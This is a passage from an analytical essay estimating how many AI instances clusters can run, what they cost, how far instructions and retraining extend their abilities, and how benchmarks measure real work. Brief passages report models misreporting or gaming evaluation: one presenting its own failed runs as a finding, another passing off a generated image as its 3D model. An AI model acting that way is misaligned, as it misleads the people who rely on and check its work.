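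|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000,000 | $3,000 | $500,003,000 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $3,000 | $53,000 |
| 1 million | $500 | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| 100 million | $5 | $3,000 | $3,005 |

The average cost per instance drops enormously between one instance and a million, but going from a million to 100 million saves only another $495 per instance, because the average can never fall below c. The total cost, F + cN, rises with every added instance.

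For human analysts, the average cost is more like f + w, where f is the cost of one person's education and w is that person's wage, because society pays f again for every analyst. Copying a model avoids this repeated expense, which is a very large advantage, but it leaves a running cost that behaves much like a wage. Patel's pennies would pay for duplicating a top engineer, but probably not for keeping the duplicate at work.

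The training cost also recurs. Developers replace their models often, so they can spread F only over the instances they run before the next model arrives. Customers who rent a model pay part of F through the price.

Running costs fall quickly if the standard of work stays the same. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $3,000 instance would cost about $230 a year later. But holders have mostly responded by running better models and more of them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Those totals include training, so they don't measure c directly, but they make it unlikely that cognition becomes almost free once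 somebody has trained the model.

### How many instances a cluster can run

Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. The weights they do use are the active parameters, and each of them requires one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with A active parameters therefore needs about 2A operations per token, and an instance producing s tokens per second needs 2As operations per second. Dividing what the cluster can supply by what one instance needs gives

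number of instances = usable operations per second / (2 × A × s).

Suppose a hypothetical cluster has 100,000 accelerators, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, and its operator can use 20% of that capacity. The cluster then supplies 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.2, or 2 × 10^19, usable operations per second. A model with 200 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second, at two operations per parameter per token, needs 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 50, or 2 × 10^13, operations per second. The cluster can therefore run a million instances, ten on each accelerator.

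The inputs are reasonable. Denain and his co-authors at Epoch AI assumed in their 2025 estimate for OpenAI that the company used 5% to 30% of its chips' rated speed and that GPT-5 had 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters.

A cluster running a million instances could do the work of anywhere from 500,000 to 18 million people, even on tasks the model can do, depending on how many tokens equal a day of human work. An instance that writes 50 tokens per second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day. If a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day, each instance does the work of 18 people. If the model needs between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day of human programming, as GPT-5 did, each instance does the work of between half a person and five people.

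The formula also leaves out the context, which matters a lot for agents. Suppose that each accelerator has 150 gigabytes of memory that it can read at 5 terabytes per second, close to NVIDIA's H200 chip, and that the operator loads one copy of a one-terabyte model onto each group of 50 accelerators. That makes 2,000 loaded copies, each of which has to serve 500 instances for the total to reach a million. Suppose also that each instance is an agent with 100,000 tokens of context and that its cache takes as much memory per token as Llama 3 70B's, or about 33 gigabytes in total.

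Memory capacity is the first problem. The weights take up 1 of a group's 7.5 terabytes, leaving 6.5 for caches. That is enough for about 200 agents per group, or 400,000 across the cluster.

Bandwidth, the rate at which the memory delivers data, is a tighter limit. At 50 tokens per second, each pass through the model has to finish in 20 milliseconds, in which time a group can read 5 terabytes. Reading the weights uses 1 terabyte, and the other 4 are enough to read about 120 caches, which limits the cluster to roughly 240,000 agents. If the memory reaches only 30% of its rated speed, as in Epoch's tests, the total falls to about 30,000.

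Engineers have found ways to recover much of this. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache to about a ninth of the size of Llama's per token, and caches that small would raise the 30,000 to nearly 290,000. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises overall output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. While an agent waits for a web page to load or a program to finish, the operator can move its cache to slower, cheaper memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, built its latest benchmark around agent traffic, with long sessions, heavy reuse of earlier prefill, bursts of sub-agents and a lot of waiting for tools.

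Tests on real hardware are more informative than the formula because so many factors raise or lower the count. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system and finds the largest number it can run at once while meeting its speed targets. NVIDIA reports results on this test of 57.5 agents per chip for its GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200, both running the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA has an interest in making its new chip look good. Still, the invented cluster has chips much like the H200, and at 1.4 agents per chip it would run 140,000 agents. For agent work, a count based on arithmetic alone can easily be several times too high.

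### Published estimates

Estimates of how many AI workers the world could run differ by a factor of several thousand, mostly because they are counts of different things.

For their 2025 estimate, Denain and his co-authors at Epoch AI first put OpenAI's hardware for running models at the equivalent of about 480,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. That was enough for about 10^25 operations a day, or 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. As a check, they multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages by 4,000 tokens each, added 25% for business customers, and got 20 trillion tokens a day. Most of the uncertainty comes from the next step, converting tokens into human working days. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers.

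A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many top-tier agents the whole world could run at once, mostly on hardware that didn't exist yet. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest ingredient in AI chips, so they used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to work out how many chips manufacturers could build, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. They got 33 million to 171 million agents. An agent can work 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so those agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 million to 700 million employees.

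The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents if they used DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of a frontier model. At NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, that implies about 33 million chips, each of which could run only one to five agents using frontier models. The choice of model therefore changes the count by a factor of 11 to 58, so any estimate of the number of agents should specify the model.

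The compute forecast in AI 2027, from April 2025, projected how many instances one leading company could run on 6% of its compute during 2027, and how fast. It based the estimate on memory capacity and bandwidth rather than operations, and assumed the company would use its own specialised chip, designed with AI help, with as much memory as about 126 H200s. The detailed projection is 300,000 instances at 230 tokens per second at the start of the year and 600,000 at 430 tokens per second by the end. The rounder, larger figure of a million copies mentioned earlier comes from the forecast's summary.

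| Estimate | Hardware | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | Tokens per day, divided by tokens per human working day | 7 million workers (90% interval 400,000 to about 300 million) |
| Li and Bye, October 2026, frontier models | All AI chips that memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 allows | Chips × agents per chip | 33–171 million agents, with the hours of 140–700 million employees |
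| Li and Bye, October 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | The same | 1.9 billion agents, with the hours of 8 billion employees |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 6% of one company's projected compute in 2027 | Memory capacity and bandwidth | 300,000–600,000 instances at 230–430 tokens per second |

We can infer little from the worldwide numbers about what any single holder could do. Epoch AI points out in a separate analysis that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Li and Bye also warn that delays in building data centres could delay the use of the chips. Equal hours of work don't imply equal output, since an agent may work faster than a person and also do worse work. On a narrower reading, the estimates do support premise 2, because even the lowest implies that one company could run far more instances than most organisations have employees.

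Li and Bye's figures also allow a rough guess at the price of an agent. They calculate that a fifth of the hardware would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if it served paying customers at current prices. The same hardware would run about 7 million to 34 million top-tier agents nonstop. Dividing the revenue by the agents' total running hours gives a price of roughly $10 to $90 an hour per agent, which includes profit and a share of F as well as the running cost. This is similar to the wages of skilled people.

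### Supply and demand

The number of instances a cluster could run matters less to a customer than the number the customer can get. Supply is growing fast. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing capacity over the same period. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than a chip's operations per second would suggest. Memory is probably a large part of the reason, since Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The 2.6-fold rise in raw computing capacity is itself slightly above the 2.25-fold annual growth that AI 2027 expected in the world's stock of AI compute, a forecast many readers thought aggressive.

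Demand seems to be growing even faster. The number of tokens that Google processes has been rising about tenfold a year, and so has one estimate of the total for all providers. If supply and demand keep growing at these rates, demand will more than double relative to supply each year.

Epoch AI compared supply with demand by first estimating how many output tokens the world's newest NVIDIA chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of total AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could produce 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000, and only 500 million with 128,000. Epoch then estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily would match the heavy use reported at Meta and Apple. So there was plenty of capacity for short requests,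 but possibly already too little for agents with long contexts.

Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind current demand are, and a token from a small model takes far less hardware than one from Kimi. Perhaps few engineers will ever use AI as heavily as Apple allows its engineers to. Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. Less than five months later, Li and Bye worried that supply might instead outgrow the available work and leave a glut of agents. Both forecasts could come true, with a shortage now and a glut after 2027.

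A chip shortage would weaken the case that the quantity of AI can be adjusted to meet demand. Growth of 4.6-fold a year is only about 14% a month, so a holder who needs ten times as many instances this month has to run them on idle chips or on chips that other users give up. An organisation facing its own emergency can usually rent what it needs, but in an emergency that affects everyone, customers bid for the same chips, much as employers would bid for the same chemists.

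### Many instances or more thought from each

The operator of a cluster can run fewer instances of a model to make each one faster. AI 2027's forecast gives an example with 1,000 of the chips it imagines for 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. If every chip holds its own copy of the model and fills its spare memory with caches, the cluster runs 440,000 instances at 45 tokens per second. If the operator instead spreads each copy over ten chips and has it serve only ten instances, the cluster runs 1,000 instances at 1,350 tokens per second. Each instance is 30 times faster, but the cluster's total output falls from 19.8 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, because the work of loading each copy's weights is shared among 10 instances instead of 440.

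The operator can also let each instance reason for longer before it answers, but the cluster will then finish fewer tasks. The hypothetical cluster with a million instances produces 50 million tokens per second. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. The cluster could finish about 43 million such tasks a day at 100,000 tokens each, or about 4.3 million at a million tokens each.

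Longer reasoning also takes more time, which extra hardware can't easily reduce. A model generates each token after the one before it, so running more instances doesn't speed up a single chain of reasoning. At 50 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take 33 minutes and a million take more than five and a half hours.

Long reasoning sessions also use more computing resources per token than short ones. The cache grows as an instance reasons, and with ordinary attention the model rereads the cache for every new token. One session of a million tokens moves about ten times as much cache data as ten separate sessions of 100,000 tokens. Compressing the cache reduces the amount in both cases, and an agent that condenses its notes as it goes can avoid some of the growth.

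This means that a claim like "the ministry could run 10,000 analysts" is incomplete unless it includes how long each analyst can think. An operator can run 10,000 quick analysts in the morning and 1,000 more thorough ones in the afternoon, whereas a ministry with 10,000 human employees can't turn them into 1,000 people with ten times as many hours in the day. AI 2027 predicted an even balance between numbers and speed through 2027, and a shift towards speed in 2028 as additional copies became less useful.

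### Copying what an instance has learned

To pass on what an agent has learned on the job, the operator has to copy the agent's context or saved notes, or train the model further on them, because duplicating the weights doesn't transfer it.

Copying the whole context, including the cache, is the most faithful method. The new instances can share one stored cache for the context they have in common, so each needs its own memory only for what comes after.

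Notes of 100,000 tokens take up less than a megabyte as text, compared with 33 gigabytes for a cache as large as Llama's. Reading them takes the model with 200 billion active parameters about 4 × 10^16 operations, or 200 seconds of one accelerator's time at 20% use. If 10,000 instances each read the notes separately, the total is only 23 days of work for one accelerator, or 20 seconds for the whole cluster. The more serious drawback is that the notes leave out anything the first agent noticed but didn't think to write down.

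Even so, Denain and his co-authors suggested that millions of AI workers could pick up missing skills very quickly by pooling what they learned on the job. Each instance would benefit from the others' mistakes, an advantage the cost formula doesn't include.

*Non-copyability as a security feature*, a LessWrong post, raises a problem with this idea. AI systems have so far been easier than humans to trick into revealing secrets. If a company's AI learns from one customer's work and then serves another, the second customer may be able to extract the first one's secrets. A human consultant also learns from every client, but can usually apply the experience without revealing the details. Copying makes the problem worse, because an attacker who finds a trick that works on one instance can try it on all the others.

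One reader of the post replied that software companies have always had to keep customers' data apart. An operator can keep separate notes for each client and delete the context at the end of the job. That should work reasonably well, but it gives up part of the advantage, since the instances no longer learn from each other's clients. A compromise is to share only general lessons, such as which customs database has errors, but it is hard to decide what counts as general. The lesson that hospital suppliers run out first seems harmless, unless the agent learned it from one supplier's accounts. The holder can therefore copy the weights anywhere, but can share an instance's experience only where the people it came from would accept.

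### Ten thousand analysts on the hardware

In the chemicals example, the government wants the equivalent of 10,000 analysts working 160 hours each within a month. If an hour of analysis takes as many tokens as GPT-5 used for an hour of programming, the whole job takes between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion tokens. Spread evenly over 30 days, that is about 62,000 to 620,000 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second each, the government needs between 1,200 and 12,000 instances running day and night. Only the top of that range is close to the number of analysts being replaced.

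That is a small amount of hardware by the industry's standards. In Epoch AI's calibrated model, one rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 tokens per second with short contexts. Capacity falls by a factor of 40 with the longest contexts, to about 10,000 tokens per second. At those rates, the job needs between a fraction of one rack and about 62 racks, out of roughly 48,000 that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025. A larger model would need more. A cloud company could still free up that much hardware in days if the government were the only customer in a hurry, but the same embargo might mean that chemical companies, hospital groups and neighbouring governments urgently need capacity too.

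The earlier estimate of $1.6 million to $16 million is incomplete because it counted only GPT-5's output tokens, at $10 per million. Agents also read text, often 25 or more tokens for each one they write, and newer frontier models may cost more. At $10 to $90 for each hour an agent runs, the job would cost between about $9 million and $800 million, compared with $80 million to $160 million for human analysts. The upper figure combines the slowest work with the highest price and is probably far too high, because newer agents often need less time for the same task. A cheaper model would also reduce the cost a lot, if it were good enough. The government should still get a quotation before assuming that the AI will be cheaper.

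Premise 2 therefore mostly holds for the 10,000 places at the desks. The government can have thousands of identical analysts on the first day and halve or double their number during the month, provided it has reserved the capacity. Sharing knowledge among them is harder. Companies would hate for their competitors and suppliers to see the most useful facts, such as how much of each chemical they have in stock. One careless answer could expose every company's records if every instance reads them all. But if each instance sees only a few companies, none can tell that three hospitals are counting on the same last shipment, so somebody has to build a protected central system that can.

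## Changing tasks by instruction alone

Premise 3 claims that one model can change tasks by instruction, with no change to its weights. This is possible because its output also depends on its context. In symbols, the model computes

P(next token | c, θ),

where θ stands for the weights and c for everything in the context. An instruction changes only c, but that is often enough to change the output completely. After a page about plumbing, the words "the valve is" will probably lead to "leaking". After a page about a heart patient, the same weights make "calcified" much more likely, because training covered both subjects.

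Instructions describe the job, and examples show what a good result looks like, which is often easier than describing one. The government in the chemicals case could include five memos that its senior officials liked. Reference documents supply facts that the weights lack, such as last month's import records. The context can also describe tools, such as a customs database. The model can then write a query as ordinary text, and the scaffolding runs it and adds the answer to the context.

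Models that can operate ordinary software need fewer custom connections to other programs. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

The switch is quick because the weights stay in the accelerators' memory and the operator only has to run prefill on the new context. In the hypothetical cluster, a group of 50 accelerators could read a briefing of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, in four seconds, while a tax inspector reading 250 words a minute would need five hours. Commercial models accept longer briefings. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article, Claude Fable 5 takes up to a million tokens of input and produces its first token of output after 108 seconds.

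Briefing is also cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million if the text is already cached. Reading the 100,000-token briefing would cost 80 cents for the first instance and 2 cents for each later one, so briefing 10,000 instances would cost about $200. Writing the briefing would cost more, since somebody who understands the problem has to do it.

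### What the model can do after the switch

Switching time doesn't measure how well the model does the new work. The government can move a model to chemistry in four seconds, but the work will be poor if the model is bad at chemistry.

However, an operator who deletes the chemicals briefing and restores the old instructions gets back exactly the model that used to summarise benefit claims, whereas a person who spends two years away from a field usually loses some of their skill.

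Instructions mostly help a model use skills it already has. Epoch AI tested this with Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. Agents played eight practice games, taking their own notes, and then two more that counted. They explored few of the available strategies and didn't get better with practice. They still struggled when Epoch gave them a detailed strategy guide. Performance improved with new weights. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI now finds that frontier models beat the median human on average and occasionally match the top human players.

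Newer models may also benefit more from the same kind of help. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that letting the model keep notes in files improved its play at another card game, Slay the Spire, three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. But a holder can't fix every weakness by adding documents. *Context Rot*, an earlier study by Kelly Hong that her Epoch AI staff profile mentions, examined how models' performance degrades as their inputs get longer.

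A model is therefore fungible only across the tasks it already does well. Suppose a model meets the required standard on 60 kinds of work out of 100. Being easy to switch makes it extremely flexible among those 60 but doesn't help with the other 40. Money, by contrast, can buy anything for sale in an ordinary market. Whoever uses the model also has to find out which 60 kinds of work it does well, which can take longer than switching it between them.

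### How wide the range is

Models can already do a wide range of short written tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Ability mostly rose across many tasks together rather than jumping in a few narrow areas, as premise 3 requires. But the researchers chose tasks that a language model could in principle handle, and their forecast of 88% to 97% success by 2030 is for work of "minimally sufficient quality", while a senior official would probably want better.

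*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is a harder test. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms, in 23 categories of work including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and input files, and passes if at least two of three human evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

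In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Evaluators judged 46% of the agents' work poor and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%.

This is good evidence for the premise, because nobody retrained the model between the ring design and the floor plan. It got a different brief and different files. But it failed on more than half of the projects, and the failures are hard to predict from how much work a project takes. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a mid-2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, found that success rates did not fall as projects took humans longer. Models took minutes to finish some art and coding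 projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Epoch AI tested models on its own work and judged them by the standards it applies to its employees. The October version covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been thrown out. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart after looking at many of Epoch's own.

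*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two newest, and found that none met the employee standard.

The same model can satisfy clients on 41% of freelance projects and still not be good enough for Epoch, partly because Epoch's pass mark is stricter. A score of 65% still counts as a failure. The work also differs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects in the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer gets a complete brief, whereas an employee often has to work out what the brief should have been. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team. Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation and provide little evidence about work such as accounting,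 but they are closer to a policy analyst's work than ring design is.

Tests of individual occupations support the same conclusion. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 mostly digital occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that no model beat people at every job task in 2025. Scores have since risen a lot. Mercor, a company that tests AI models, wrote an extended version with tasks that developers couldn't have seen. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the original but 62.9% on Mercor's version. Fable 5 dropped from 78.6% to 65.3%, yet moved from last to first among the five models Mercor lists. Mercor's tasks may simply be harder, but the change in ranking suggests that some models had also become unusually good at the original test. A government with an unfamiliar problem should pay more attention to the lower scores.

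In mid-2026, AI agents still performed very poorly on the longest professional tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, and agents fully completed fewer than 1% of those in its hardest tier on average. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* gives somewhat higher figures, 2.6% for the hardest tier and 26.2% overall. It also describes a set-up that used $630 of computing and 763 million tokens but succeeded only 2.9% of the time. These results are for older models such as Opus 4.7, so they are probably out of date as a measure of the frontier. They do show that paying for the same model to work longer doesn't always overcome its limitations.

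### Consistency and vision

A model that can do a job may not do it every time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all of k independent attempts. (*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using agents in companies, contrasts it with success on a single attempt.)

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The Google researchers built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once. Of the 18 models they then tested, the best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, and the worst of the 18 scored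 well under 25%.

Small error rates matter more when a job has many steps. If a memo depends on 20 simple readings and each is right 97% of the time, all 20 will be right about 54% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Either an analyst or a model can do better than that by checking the work.

Visual questions made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. Models show the same weakness on other tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, and models do consistently worse on them. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, the best model was right on all three tries for 103 of 161 tasks. Making more tool calls didn't reliably help either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

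This matters to anyone using a model for chemical supply chains. Much of the information will be in text tables, which models read well, but some will be in scanned delivery notes and pipework diagrams.

### How quickly the range is growing

The obvious reply is that the gaps keep closing. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 passed 15.8% of projects in mid-2026, and Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% in November. Anthropic's score for reading charts rose from 44.8% with Fable 5.1 to 73.4% with Fable 5.2. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. In an Epoch and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

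Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, suggests in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He still found important areas where it falls well behind people, and he thinks these gaps are harder to describe than before because they are no longer simple errors.

This reply is a strong one against anyone who treats the 2.5% figure as a permanent limit. A person's range doesn't more than double in five months, and a holder who can't get a job done today may only have to wait for the next release. But most of that growth comes from new weights, so it isn't evidence that instruction can extend what the old ones can do. Some of it comes from better set-ups. The Center for AI Safety gave the mid-2026 models stronger software and more time than the first agents had, so the headline scores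 don't show how much each change contributed.

Someone with access to several models can also use one where another is weak. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a record score of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but shows it trailing Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in 11 fields but calls it bad at software engineering. A customer can send the mathematics to one company and the programming to another. Choosing between models doesn't help where all of them are weak, as they are on the open-ended parts of Epoch's work, and someone who holds only one set of weights can't do it.

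### Setting up the work

To do useful work in practice, a model needs permission to use the right systems, software suited to the job, and someone to check the results, as well as instructions.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an idea of what access involves. It covers six business functions, such as finance and customer support, with 47 tools, and scores agents on whether customer records, inboxes and calendars end up in the right state. The best score in Anthropic's comparison is 53.9%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. The tools are already connected in the test, but in a ministry someone has to decide which records an agent may read and which it may change, and getting that approved could easily take longer than the rest of the switch.

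Tools and computing time cost money too. For the mid-2026 Remote Labor Index tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

The holder pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. If a is the cost of an attempt, v the cost of checking it and p the share of work that passes, then

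cost per accepted project = (a + v) / p.

Evaluators took 11.4 minutes each on average, so three of them would cost about $28 per attempt at a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour. If every attempt also used the full $150, an accepted project would have cost about $1,130 at Fable 5's pass rate of 15.8%, and about $430 at a pass rate of 41.3%. The mean price of the human work was $633. The same model at the same price per attempt can therefore cost more or less than human work, depending on its pass rate in the field.

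Checking is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models' work. It then passed far too much of the work of newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work when humans passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when humans passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed, which a reviewer could notice only by opening the 3D file.

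A developer's rules can also limit which tasks a rented model can do. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance in parts of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and send many flagged questions to weaker models. Anthropic offers wider access to cybersecurity teams and life scientists it has verified. A ministry asking which toxic chemicals a waterworks could substitute for others might well set off these safeguards, so it should check before the emergency.

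### Ten thousand briefed analysts

With instruction alone, the government could put 10,000 instances to work the day the briefing is ready. They would probably be very good at searching product catalogues for the banned chemicals, combining import records, and drafting questions for each company. They could read thousands of published safety reports in an afternoon. I expect no human team could match this in the first week.

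They would be less reliable at judging whether a hospital's estimate of its own stocks is believable, or at noticing that the ministry has asked the wrong question. Those are the open-ended parts of the job, and models did worst on open-ended work in Epoch's tests.

None of the tests directly measures how often a senior official would accept the memos, but Epoch's results suggest that many would need revision. If an analyst would spend 16 hours on each memo, the whole job of 1.6 million hours would produce 100,000 memos. Checking each one once for 11.4 minutes would take 19,000 hours, or 119 people working full-time for the month. But the evaluators in the Remote Labor Index had a professional's finished version to compare with, and the ministry won't have one. If each check took an hour, the ministry would need 625 full-time reviewers who know something about chemicals.

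If the government can find only 50 people, they can check 8,000 memos, or 8% of the total. They should check the most important memos, such as those on hospitals and waterworks, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many are wrong. Within days, the government would have a broad and fairly good first survey, plus a short list of things the model keeps getting wrong. It would need people or further training to handle those.

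## Retraining and specialisation

A better briefing won't fix some of the mistakes on the government's list. The model may keep misreading scanned delivery notes, or treat two grades of a solvent as interchangeable when only one is safe for dialysis machines. According to Premise 4, further training closes such gaps quickly, and its cost is spread across every copy.

Epoch AI thinks that if a model can solve a task at all, letting it reason for longer is often a better use of compute than training it more. But training can also let a model solve tasks that it couldn't solve with any amount of extra reasoning.

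The holder of a model can train a small add-on without changing the model's weights, update all the weights, or build a new model. The most compute-intensive of these options takes more than a million times as much compute as the least.

### A small add-on

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each matrix W and trains a correction to it:

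W' = W + BA.

B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. If W is 8,192 × 8,192 and the "rank" is 16, then B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192. W holds about 67 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 262,000, or one for every 256 in W. Multiplying B by A gives a correction as large as W, but a constrained one, since each of its 8,192 rows has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows. (In practice a constant also scales the correction up or down.)

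A rank-16 add-on across the whole of Llama 3 70B has about 207 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model's own weights. That is about as much memory as the cache for 1,300 tokens of one conversation.

The saving in arithmetic is smaller. For an N × N matrix W, ordinary training takes N² multiplications to run each token forwards, N² to pass the error back, and N² to work out how W should change. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out that LoRA skips the last step and adds only 6NR multiplications for an add-on of rank R. The total falls from 3N² to 2N² + 6NR, which at rank 16 is 67% of the original.

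LoRA needs far less memory than training all the weights, which requires storing a precise copy of each weight, its latest correction and usually two running averages. If each of these values takes four bytes, a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes to train but only one to run. According to Thinking Machines, training all the weights usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the model, whereas LoRA takes little more hardware than running it.

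Suppose the government has 10,000 worked examples of chemicals analysis, each 10,000 tokens long. Training an add-on for the model with 200 billion active parameters would take about 56 accelerator-hours at 40% use, so 50 accelerators could finish in a little over an hour.

An add-on can learn as much as full retraining if the dataset is small enough. Thinking Machines compared add-ons of ranks 1 to 512 with full retraining on Llama and Qwen models. Add-ons that covered all the layers did just as well on small and medium-sized datasets, but learning slowed once the data exceeded an add-on's capacity. Text carries roughly one bit of information per token, and a network can store about two bits per parameter, so the Llama add-on can store the information in at most 400 million tokens. That is plenty for 10,000 memos but far too little for the tens of trillions of tokens used in pre-training.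 Dataset size may also partly explain the less favourable result in an older paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which tested LoRA on programming and mathematics with up to about 20 billion tokens.

### Changing every weight

The simplest way to retrain a model is supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to predict the tokens of somebody else's good answers. Updating all the weights this way on the same 10,000 examples takes about 83 accelerator-hours, which would cost about $250 at a hypothetical rent of $3 an hour per accelerator.

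In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a practice task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Nobody has to write an example answer, but the model has to generate an enormous amount of text. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* reports that attempts at frontier tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens, which cost $1.50 at Grok 4's price at the time. Using a task five times, with 64 attempts each time, would therefore cost $480 in compute. Mechanize expected this to rise to a few thousand dollars within a year. The company sells practice tasks, and it argues that the high cost of compute is a reason to buy better ones.

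With 1,000 such tasks, the example model would generate 32 billion tokens. Generating and training on them takes about 44,000 accelerator-hours, or $133,000 at the same rent. This is more than 500 times the cost of the supervised run.

An RL run is also hard to speed up, because each round of attempts should use the model as updated by the previous round. At 32 tasks per round, the run needs about 156 rounds. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens per second, so the run lasts at least 3.6 days however many chips the holder has, unless the rounds overlap.

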